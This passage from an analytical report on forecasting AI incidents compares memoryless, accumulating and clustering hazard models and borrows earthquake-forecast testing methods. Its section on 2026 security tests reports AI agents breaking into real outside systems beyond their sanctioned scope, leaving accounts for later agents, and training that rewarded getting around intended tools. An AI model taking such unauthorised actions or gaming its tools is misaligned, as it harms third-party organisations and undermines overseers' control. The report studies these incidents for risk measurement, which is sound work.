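A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no more agreement than expected by chance. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for reporting delays never produced a significant correlation.

Part of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incident in 46 of the 85 months compared, while the state had at least one collision report every month. (The stated period, January 2019 to February 2025, is 74 months.) The phases matched in about 13 of the remaining 39 months, which is still poor. The database also missed changes that a forecaster would need to know about. When Cruise suspended its robotaxis in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents recorded in the database rose slightly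 over the following six months.

California's mileage data cover December 2020 to November 2024, when companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The exact 95% interval is 1.2 to 2.3, assuming a memoryless process. The monthly rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years, but it varied so much that the decline was not statistically significant ($p=0.27$). Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, rather than rising risk, explains the number of incidents, which is consistent with the data but not established by them.

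The numerator is also a problem because the incidents come from several states and include Teslas under human supervision, whereas the miles are autonomous miles in California. Dividing the mandatory collision reports by the same miles would be a better measure. To test for accumulation, an analyst would also need the miles each fleet had driven since its last collision, and would have to restart the count whenever the software changed substantially.

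### The security tests of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several organisations disclosed that AI models had acted against real outside systems during security tests. Developers run these tests before release to find out what an attacker could do with a model. The announcements came close together, which made the failures seem to have happened one after another.

| Case | When it happened | When it became public |
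|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | September 9 |
| Anthropic, three incidents with other models | April 2026 at the earliest, July 23 at the latest | July 30 |
| OpenAI models enter systems at Hugging Face | July 9–13 | July 16, with OpenAI's role named on July 21 |
| Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | July 25–28 | August 4 |
| Meta | Not known | By August 26 |

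Fortune (2026) gives the dates of the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Tom's Hardware reports the five-day gap between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions the Meta case but does not date it.

Much of the clustering in reported incidents came from one company's search of its records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on July 23 because of OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents the next day. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had noticed anything. Without the search, these incidents might never have entered a public record, and a forecaster would have treated the spring as a period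 with few incidents.

The fourth incident was older still. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first review had missed some records, which staff found in August while preparing material for an outside investigation. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, many of them unrelated to security tests, and found no further cases as severe. If other developers' reviews were as thorough, fewer old incidents should emerge over the next few months, so a drop in announcements would not show that systems had become safer.

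AISI's case was different, because its own monitoring caught the activity within days. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations while trying to complete a test. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Since this case and OpenAI's both date from July, the events may have clustered a little. If the six incidents other than Meta's had fallen at random between January 1 and July 28, the chance of at least two in the final 20 days would be about 11%. That figure overstates the evidence for clustering, because anyone choosing the 20-day window has already seen the dates. Developers were probably also running more tests on more capable models by July, which would raise the incident rate without any clustering.

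The evidence of triggering is better within individual cases. AISI reports that one agent left messages and accounts that later agents found and used. At OpenAI, agents also broke into the company's own systems on July 19, and Axios reports that a model in a separate test that day used material earlier agents had left behind. In both cases one failure made another easier, much as each earthquake makes others more likely in the epidemic-type model. But each case was confined to one organisation's systems, and neither suggests that an incident at OpenAI made an incident at AISI more likely.

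The size of any cluster also depends on how an analyst defines and counts incidents. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs, all in exercises built by the same outside partner and all with internet access that a configuration error had left open. They could count as seven events, four events or a single fault. AISI identified 19 actions in ten runs but stresses that these were not separate incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many as an unsolved question. The European Union's category of "serious incident" requires actual harm, so it would exclude a failed attempt, while the AI Incident Database accepts near misses.

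Exposure is easier to measure for these incidents than for most. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, ten of 122 runs (8%) went out of scope. The two rates are not directly comparable, because AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted failed attempts. Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 went out of scope, compared with one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's runs were not independent, since some agents built on what others had left.

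### The case for accumulation

The sociologist Barry Turner's *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) gives the best-known account of how organisations drift towards disaster. During an "incubation period", small faults and misunderstood warnings pile up unnoticed because they don't fit what people believe about the risks. A triggering event then exposes them, and the organisation revises its beliefs and rules. This is close to a renewal model, with the revision restarting the clock.

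The theory requires an incident to lead to a "good-as-new" repair, one that returns the risk to its starting level. Suppose an organisation acquires one hidden weakness a month, and each weakness has a 0.5% chance per month of causing an incident. After two years without an incident there are 24 weaknesses, and the chance of an incident in the next month is about 11%. If an incident then leads to a review that removes all of them, the chance drops almost to zero. If staff fix only the weakness that caused the incident, 23 remain and the chance is still about 11%.

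Safety margins can also erode without any new fault. When people cut a precaution and nothing goes wrong, they take this as evidence that the precaution was unnecessary, so the quiet period itself helps to raise the hazard.

The 2026 cases show some of the features Turner described. Axios reports that an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27. On-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, and the intrusion at Hugging Face began 12 days later. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around their intended tools, and that in one run the models did this increasingly often. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

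These accounts make incubation plausible, but they all work backward from an incident. A forecaster also needs to know how often similar warnings are not followed by one. If a developer gets 50 such warnings a year and one precedes a serious incident, each warning implies a 2% chance of a serious incident. Such figures are hard to find, and Sidhu and colleagues note that AI, unlike mature high-risk industries, has no widely adopted system for recording near misses.

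The cases can also be explained without accumulating hazard. Anthropic's configuration error had existed since at least January. If it stayed the same, each run carried a similar risk regardless of how much time had passed without an incident, and any increase in risk came from running more tests or testing more capable models. AISI's outdated judgement became more dangerous because the models changed, which is also a trend rather than accumulation.

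The sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is often cited alongside Turner, but it supports accumulation less directly. Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. An agent that can take thousands of actions across connected systems in a few days seems to fit that description. But complexity and tight coupling are properties of the design, so the theory is compatible with a constant hazard as long as the design stays the same. If developers connect more systems, the hazard follows a trend.

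### The case for a falling hazard

Software engineers often expect the opposite of accumulation, because testing exposes faults and people fix them. In the model that Jelinski and Moranda introduced in 1972, a program starts with $N$ faults, each with hazard $\phi$. After $k$ failures and perfect repairs, the hazard is

$$h=\phi\,(N-k).$$

If each of 20 faults has a hazard of 0.01 a month, the first failure comes after five months on average. Once ten faults are repaired, the average wait for the next failure is ten months. Goel and Okumoto's 1979 model replaces the drop in the failure rate at each repair with a smooth decline. It treats failures as a Poisson process whose rate falls by the same percentage every month, so the expected number of failures by time $t$ is $a(1-e^{-bt})$.

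Both this theory and Turner's predict a safer period after an incident, so a lull is not evidence for one over the other. In Turner's account the hazard climbs again during the quiet, while in the Jelinski-Moranda model it stays at its new, lower level until the next failure. Telling them apart therefore requires several cycles of incident, repair and quiet, with few other changes along the way.

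There is some evidence that repairs work. Anthropic built a simulated version of its most worrying incident and found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30% to real systems, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Its new live monitoring also reliably caught the behaviours seen in the incidents. OpenAI's figures imply that the share of undesired chatbot responses in self-harm conversations fell from about 60% to 8% during 2025. Those conversations were selected for difficulty, so neither percentage is a rate for ordinary use.

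The Jelinski-Moranda model assumes a fixed program, but AI developers replace their models every few months and add tools and permissions in between. If each release brings four new faults of the same size, the monthly hazard rises by 0.04 at every release, no matter how recently the last incident occurred. Repairs may only offset this increase.

Repairs also depend on someone being able to make them. Uber suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a fatal crash in 2018. In contrast, no company could recall deepfake tools, because anonymous users had copied them thousands of times. Abraham and colleagues found that their adjusted measure of deepfake risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. Even for vehicles, the safer period after a crash may appear only because hazard is measured per month. A suspended fleet drives no miles, so its hazard per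 month drops to zero even if its hazard per mile is unchanged.

Abraham and colleagues compared the incidents recorded in the database in the six months before and after each of 17 events involving autonomous vehicles, including fatal crashes, new regulations and suspensions. None of the events had a statistically significant effect. Of the eight they expected to reduce risk, three were followed by a fall in recorded incidents and four by a rise. The database tracks actual collisions poorly, so these results are weak evidence that nothing changed, but they don't show that the hazard resets after major events.

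### Why severe incidents cannot settle it

Forecasters most want to predict severe incidents, but the record has very few. Under the severity ratings that Abraham and colleagues used, three of the 75 autonomous vehicle incidents were "substantial" and none were "severe". The three involved an app that sent drivers towards a wildfire, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver assistance, and a Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. Known fatal crashes in 2016 and 2018 were in neither category, apparently because the ratings measured national or social impact instead of injuries. The paper also gives two dates for the Cruise case, January and October 2023.

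Three events in 128 months give a rate of 0.28 a year, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.82. There are only two completed gaps between them, and the events have little in common. At this rate, it would take 25 years to observe the seven or so gaps needed to distinguish a process with an aperiodicity of 0.5 from a memoryless one, and the vehicles, rules and reporting would have to stay much the same throughout.

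## How to test the competing models on future AI events

Severe incidents at any one AI developer are too rare to show whether the hazard accumulates. A test that combined many developers and several kinds of event could gather enough data within a few years if forecasters committed to their forecasts beforehand. Seismologists have run tests like this since 2006, and AI forecasters could copy most of the method.

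### How seismologists run their tests

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP) grew out of a Californian experiment whose participants had to submit their forecasts before January 1, 2006. By 2018 it had four testing centres, which together had tested more than 400 models and model versions. According to *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability* (Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues, 2018), participants agree before each experiment on the region, the period, the division into cells by place and magnitude, the source of the earthquake data and the scoring methods. Each forecaster then states how many earthquakes to expect in every cell. If a forecast changes over time, the forecaster hands over the software and the testing centre runs it. Schorlemmer and colleagues call this "zero degrees of freedom", meaning that nobody can adjust a forecast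 or reinterpret an earthquake afterwards.

The rules make no exception for honest mistakes. In the first Italian experiment, a bug caused one of the four daily models to forecast 342 times as many earthquakes as occurred. The modellers corrected the code during the experiment, but Taroni, Marzocchi and colleagues (2018) had to score the original version in *Prospective CSEP evaluation*.

A trial run on old data can catch errors in the forecasts before the real test begins. Werner, Zechar and colleagues (2010), in *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts*, ran one for the long-term Italian forecasts and found that several modellers had used the wrong magnitude scale. Forecasters then submitted 15 revised forecasts and two new ones before the five-year test began.

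### What the Italian tests taught about scoring

The Italian participants had agreed to treat the number of earthquakes in each cell as a Poisson variable, whose variance equals its mean. But Italy's earthquake counts for the five-year periods from 1907 to 2006 had a mean of 8.55 and a variance of 23.73. With the variance that far above the mean, even a forecast with the correct average would fail the number test too often.

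Werner and colleagues therefore repeated the number test over five ten-year periods with a negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter for the extra variation. Five forecasts each failed the Poisson version in one period and passed the negative binomial version in all five. But the wider intervals also made poor forecasts harder to reject. A sixth forecast, which expected far too few earthquakes, failed the Poisson version in four periods but passed the negative binomial version in all five. Both versions rejected it only when the test used a 57-year record. Werner and colleagues concluded that the Poisson assumption risked false rejections only in borderline cases. CSEP has since introduced tests based on the negative binomial, which Biondini used in a doctoral thesis on Italian earthquakes.

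Comparing two forecasts is easier than deciding whether one of them is consistent with the data. Brehmer (2024) notes that the Poisson score can compare forecasts of average counts even if the counts are not Poisson. Apart from a term that is the same for every forecast, a forecast of $\lambda$ scores $n\log\lambda-\lambda$ when $n$ events occur. If the true mean is $\mu$, the expected score is $\mu\log\lambda-\lambda$, which is highest at $\lambda=\mu$ whatever the distribution of $n$. *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts* (2024) develops such comparisons for five Italian models.

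A forecaster should also never give a possible event a probability of zero. One Italian model ruled out earthquakes above magnitude 6.25 in part of western Sicily, so it scored minus infinity for the decade that included a magnitude 6.39 earthquake there in 1968.

### Information gain per event

Forecasters usually report the difference between two models as the information gain per event, which is the difference in log-likelihood divided by the number of events $N$. For Poisson forecasts A and B,

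$$G=\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{events}}\log\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_B}-(\Lambda_A-\Lambda_B)\right].$$

Here $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ are the expected numbers of events under models A and B in the cell where each event occurred, and $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$ are the expected totals. The gain is in nats if the logarithms are natural. If the totals are equal and A's rate was always twice B's where events occurred, the gain is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats per event.

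In Italy the best daily model was a version of the epidemic-type clustering model. Over 97 earthquakes it gained 290 nats over a reference model with constant rates, or about 3 nats per earthquake. That is equivalent to forecasting a rate about 20 times as high as the reference model's where and when the earthquakes struck. Most of the gain came during a destructive sequence in Emilia in 2012. The three-month models did badly partly because that sequence began near the end of one of their forecast periods, before they could update. A clustering forecast for AI incidents would have the same problem if it were updated only once a quarter.

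A high score does not necessarily support a forecast's assumptions about timing. In the five-year results, a forecast that used the Brownian passage time model on known faults came first of 19, with a gain of 0.77 nats per earthquake, but Taroni and colleagues credit the fault locations rather than accumulating hazard. Ten of the 14 earthquakes belonged to the Emilia sequence, and five struck in a single cell. They add that five-year forecasts without updates are better suited to testing where earthquakes happen than when. Iturrieta, Bayona and colleagues extended the test to ten years in *Evaluation of a Decade-Long Prospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in Italy* and again found that fault information helped, as did earthquake catalogues more than a century long. An AI forecast could likewise win by including data on which developers have the most incidents, whatever it assumed about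 memory.

The choice of score can also change the ranking. One five-year earthquake model ranked 17th by information gain but second on a score that treats forecasts as bets and limits the loss on each. It had forecast most of the earthquakes well but given a few of them almost no chance. Log-likelihood is the better main score for rare, severe events because it heavily penalizes giving a low probability to an event that then happens. Reporting a second score as well shows whether a few events decided the result.

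### Designing the test for AI

A test on future AI events would need a written definition of the event and a judge who works for neither the developers nor the forecasters. The judge would date incidents by when they happened and ignore reports received after a deadline, such as six months after the end of each quarter. The rules would also have to specify how to count repeats of the same fault and how to assign an incident that involves several companies. Seismologists have a similar difficulty with forecasts for particular geological faults, where Schorlemmer and colleagues describe matching a real rupture to one of the forecast ruptures as an unsolved problem.

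The organisers would then divide the field into cells. Ten developers and four domains, such as security, vehicles, health advice and finance, would make 40 cells, each scored every quarter. Incident rates can differ between cells, but a cell should mean roughly the same thing for each developer. For capability jumps, the cells could be separate metrics, with a rule for how to count a single system that sets records on several at once.

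The forecasters would submit a memoryless, an accumulating and a clustering forecast for every cell, each as working software. All three should use the same estimates of exposure and the same long-run rate for each cell, so that they differ only in how they treat past events. The baseline should therefore be a Poisson model with a changing rate, since a constant-rate model would lose to any model that included growth in AI use. *How to quantify earthquake predictability?* notes that earthquake forecasters similarly use the epidemic-type model as their benchmark because it is the strongest available.

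There will be too few incidents to estimate a separate hazard curve for each cell. Molchan and Romashkova (2013), in *Forecasting ability of a multi-renewal seismicity model for Italy*, analyse a renewal model that handles this by giving 34 zones hazards of the same shape but different heights. If $S_0(t)$ is the shared survival function, zone $i$ has

$$S_i(t)=S_0(t)^{\kappa_i},$$

where $\kappa_i$ multiplies the hazard. Even so, 26 of the zones had no more than four large earthquakes each in 404 years, and Molchan and Romashkova consider a prospective test unrealistic in most zones. The fitted hazard was also highest just after an earthquake and levelled off after about 20 years. An AI test should likewise let the data choose between a rising and a falling hazard.

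After each quarter, the judge would compare the total number of events with each forecast and calculate the log-likelihood over all cells. The organisers would simulate each model many times to find out how much the totals should vary, instead of assuming Poisson variation.

### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Forty cells each average one incident a year, and the judge records whether each cell had at least one incident during a quarter. The accumulating model draws the intervals between incidents from a gamma distribution with shape 4, which has an aperiodicity of 0.5. In the clustering model, each incident triggers an average of 0.5 more, and the extra hazard falls by 63% every quarter.

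| Time since the last incident | Cells | Memoryless | Accumulating | Clustering | Cells with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 12 | 22% | 1.9% | 36% | 4 |
| One year | 16 | 22% | 39% | 12% | 3 |
| Two years | 12 | 22% | 50% | 12% | 2 |
| **Expected and actual total** | 40 | 8.8 | 12.4 | 7.7 | 9 |
| **Log-likelihood** | | −21.3 | −33.5 | −21.2 | |

All three models pass the number test. The accumulating model predicted about three more incidents than occurred, but the standard deviation of its total is 2.7. Its log-likelihood is much lower than the others' because four incidents occurred in cells where it had given an incident a very low probability. The record is about 200,000 times less probable under the accumulating model than under the memoryless one, a loss of 1.4 nats per incident. The clustering model's log-likelihood is only 0.15 nats higher in total than the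 memoryless model's, which is no real evidence either way.

Suppose the judge decides that the four incidents in the first row repeated earlier ones and should not count. The scores become −16.3 for the memoryless model, −17.8 for the accumulating model and −18.8 for the clustering model. Clustering drops from first place to last, and the accumulating model now fails the number test, with five incidents against 12.4 expected. This decision changes the result more than anything else in the example, so the organisers have to set the rule for repeats before the quarter begins.

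### How many events are needed

The length of a test depends on how much information each interval provides. Suppose the true intervals follow a gamma distribution with shape $k$, whose aperiodicity is $1/\sqrt{k}$, and the forecasters know the mean. The average gain over an exponential with the same mean is

$$\log k-\log\Gamma(k)+(k-1)\,\psi(k)-k+1$$

nats per interval, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\psi$ is the derivative of its logarithm. This is 0.36 for shape 4 and 0.12 for shape 2. A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 corresponds to 3.0 nats.

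| | Shape 4 (aperiodicity 0.5) | Shape 2 (aperiodicity 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals until the average gain reaches 20 to 1 | 8 | 26 |
| Intervals for a 90% chance of reaching 20 to 1 | about 16 | about 58 |
| Intervals until the average gain reaches 20 to 1 for the memoryless model, if it is true | 3 | 16 |

Eight intervals would be a poor target even for the more regular process, because many tests of that length would fall short of 20 to 1 by chance. Sixteen is close to the 15 to 20 events that Kagan and colleagues say a decisive test usually needs. Their figure is a rule of thumb that doesn't assume a particular distribution, and it would be much too low for detecting mild regularity. The last row is lower because a memoryless process soon produces a short interval that is very unlikely under the accumulating model.

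The fast-fading clusters that follow earthquakes are much easier to detect. The Italian daily model gained 3 nats per event, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 20 to 1 from a single event, although part of that gain came from predicting locations.

Having to estimate the mean adds little to the number of intervals needed if they all come from one source. For shape 4, a forecaster who does not know the mean needs about nine intervals instead of eight. The increase is larger when the intervals come from many cells, each with its own unknown mean, because a cell's first interval gives no information about regularity without another to compare it with. Two intervals from each of eight cells provide about 3.1 nats, so the forecaster needs 16 intervals instead of eight. Sharing information about rates between similar cells would reduce the number needed.

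If forecasters fix the mean in advance and get it wrong, the result can reverse. For shape 4, an error in the mean lowers the accumulating model's score four times as much as the memoryless model's. If both use a mean that is more than about 36% too short or 71% too long, the memoryless model scores better on average even though the hazard accumulates. Nishenko's intervals were probably much too short and could have had this effect. If the mean is estimated from five earlier intervals, the average gain falls to 0.28 nats, and the test needs about 11 new intervals.

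The "substantial" autonomous vehicle incidents came at a rate of 0.28 a year, so 16 intervals would take 57 years. Forty cells averaging one incident a year could provide enough intervals within two years if the incidents were independent. Some would not be independent, because developers use the same contractors and software. Testing the models on less severe incidents is more practical, although the most severe ones may follow a different pattern.

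### Scoring a real forecast

A model published in November 2025 is an example of a forecast that can be scored against real incidents. The model is a Poisson regression fitted to annual totals from the AI Incident Database, with a change of slope in 2021 and an adjustment for the part of 2025 already recorded. Its median forecast for 2025 was 302 incidents, but the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, counted 362.

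If the count were a Poisson variable with a mean of 302, its standard deviation would be 17.4. The actual count would then be about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, which would happen by chance about once in 2,000 years.

The forecast allowed for more variation than this, however. Its prediction intervals came from simulations with a negative binomial growth process, and the modellers widened them until they covered the results for 2022, 2023 and 2024. Actual totals in those years were 8%, 24% and 5% above the forecasts. If errors of about 15% are typical, the standard deviation for 2025 is about 48 and the miss is 1.2 standard deviations. That is not a clear failure, but it was the fourth underestimate in a row, which suggests that the model is biased.

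The intervals are hard to assess. Their published width averaged 1.68 in the three test years, presumably as a multiple of the forecast, so an interval for 2025 would have been about 500 incidents wide and would almost certainly have included 362. The 90% interval for 2030 runs from about 1,250 to 2,500, a width of only 0.66 times the median of 1,902. It makes little sense for a forecast five years ahead to be more precise than one for the next year. The intervals covered all three test years, but this is weak evidence of good calibration, because intervals that cover only 70% of outcomes would do so about a third of the time.

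The model's description also gives two figures for 2025. Its table lists 302, but the text bases its growth figures on "215 in 2025". The figure of 215 is the total for 2024 in the same table and in the model's own tests, so the text probably uses the wrong year. The headline growth to 2030 is about 6-fold to 12-fold from 215 but only 4-fold to 8-fold from 302.

Late entries also change the count being forecast. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which republishes the AI Index series, warns that the database keeps adding incidents to past years. The November forecast scaled up the incidents recorded so far but did not separately adjust for reporting delays, which the modellers left for future work. Some of the 60 missing incidents may have happened before the forecast and been added to the database after it. A proper test would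 have named the database version used to score the forecast.

The median forecast for 2026 is 438 incidents. The database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, an annual pace of 592 by entry date but only about 200 by event date, before late entries arrive. The full-year count won't be settled until well into 2027. With errors of 15%, the forecast would be consistent with any count from about 325 to 550.

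Even a perfect forecast of these yearly totals would not show whether the process has memory. Under the Poisson score, the forecast of 302 beats a forecast of no growth from 215 by 36 nats, which is overwhelming evidence for a rising trend. But repeating the previous year's growth of 44% would have given 310, which was slightly closer to the actual count. Memoryless, accumulating and clustering models could all have the same rising trend and forecast 302 incidents. To distinguish them, a forecaster would need the date of each incident and the time since the previous one from the same source.

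Other projections are even harder to score. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) uses the OECD monitor to construct three scenarios for 2030. The worst has more than 2,500 incidents and hazards a month, the middle one about 1,000, and the best fewer than today. The scenarios have no probabilities attached, and almost any outcome would fit one of them. The middle scenario amounts to about 12,000 a year, roughly six times the median forecast for the AI Incident Database, largely because the two sources count different things.

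### Acting before the result is known

Until a test has run, a forecaster can average the three models' probabilities, weighted by how plausible each model seems. After each quarter, the weight $w_m$ on model $m$ changes according to the likelihood $L_m$ that it gave the observed record:

$$w_m^{\text{new}}=\frac{w_m L_m}{\sum_j w_j L_j}.$$

In the invented example, the three models start with equal weights, and the forecast chance that a cell that has just had an incident will have another in the next quarter is 20%. The first set of results changes the weights to 54% on the clustering model, 46% on the memoryless model and about two in a million on the accumulating model, which raises the forecast for such a cell to 29%.

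The weight of two in a million is far too extreme after a single quarter, since the incidents may have shared a cause and the accumulating model may have failed only because its mean was wrong. One safeguard is to give every model a minimum weight of, say, 5%. The Italian results support averaging. Nobody could have known beforehand which daily model would do best, but Taroni and colleagues found that two combinations of the models, which shifted weight towards the best performer, did about as well as that model alone.

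A forecaster should also check whether the choice of model would change any decision. Suppose that a quarter of extra monitoring costs \$500,000 and would prevent an incident that costs \$5 million. The monitoring is worthwhile if the chance of an incident is above 10%. In the example, the chance is above 10% under all three models in cells that have been quiet for a year or two, so the company should monitor those cells whichever model is right. If monitoring cost \$750,000, the threshold would be 15%, and monitoring those cells would not be worthwhile under the clustering model.

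Just after an incident, the models lead to different decisions even at the lower price. Monitoring is worth buying under the memoryless and clustering models, and at the equally weighted average chance of 20%, but not under the accumulating model, which puts the chance at only 1.9%. If the accumulating model is right, the company spends \$500,000 to avoid an expected loss of \$95,000, wasting \$405,000. With a one-third weight on that model, finding out which model is right would be worth up to \$135,000 for each such decision. At a 5% weight, it would be worth about \$20,000.
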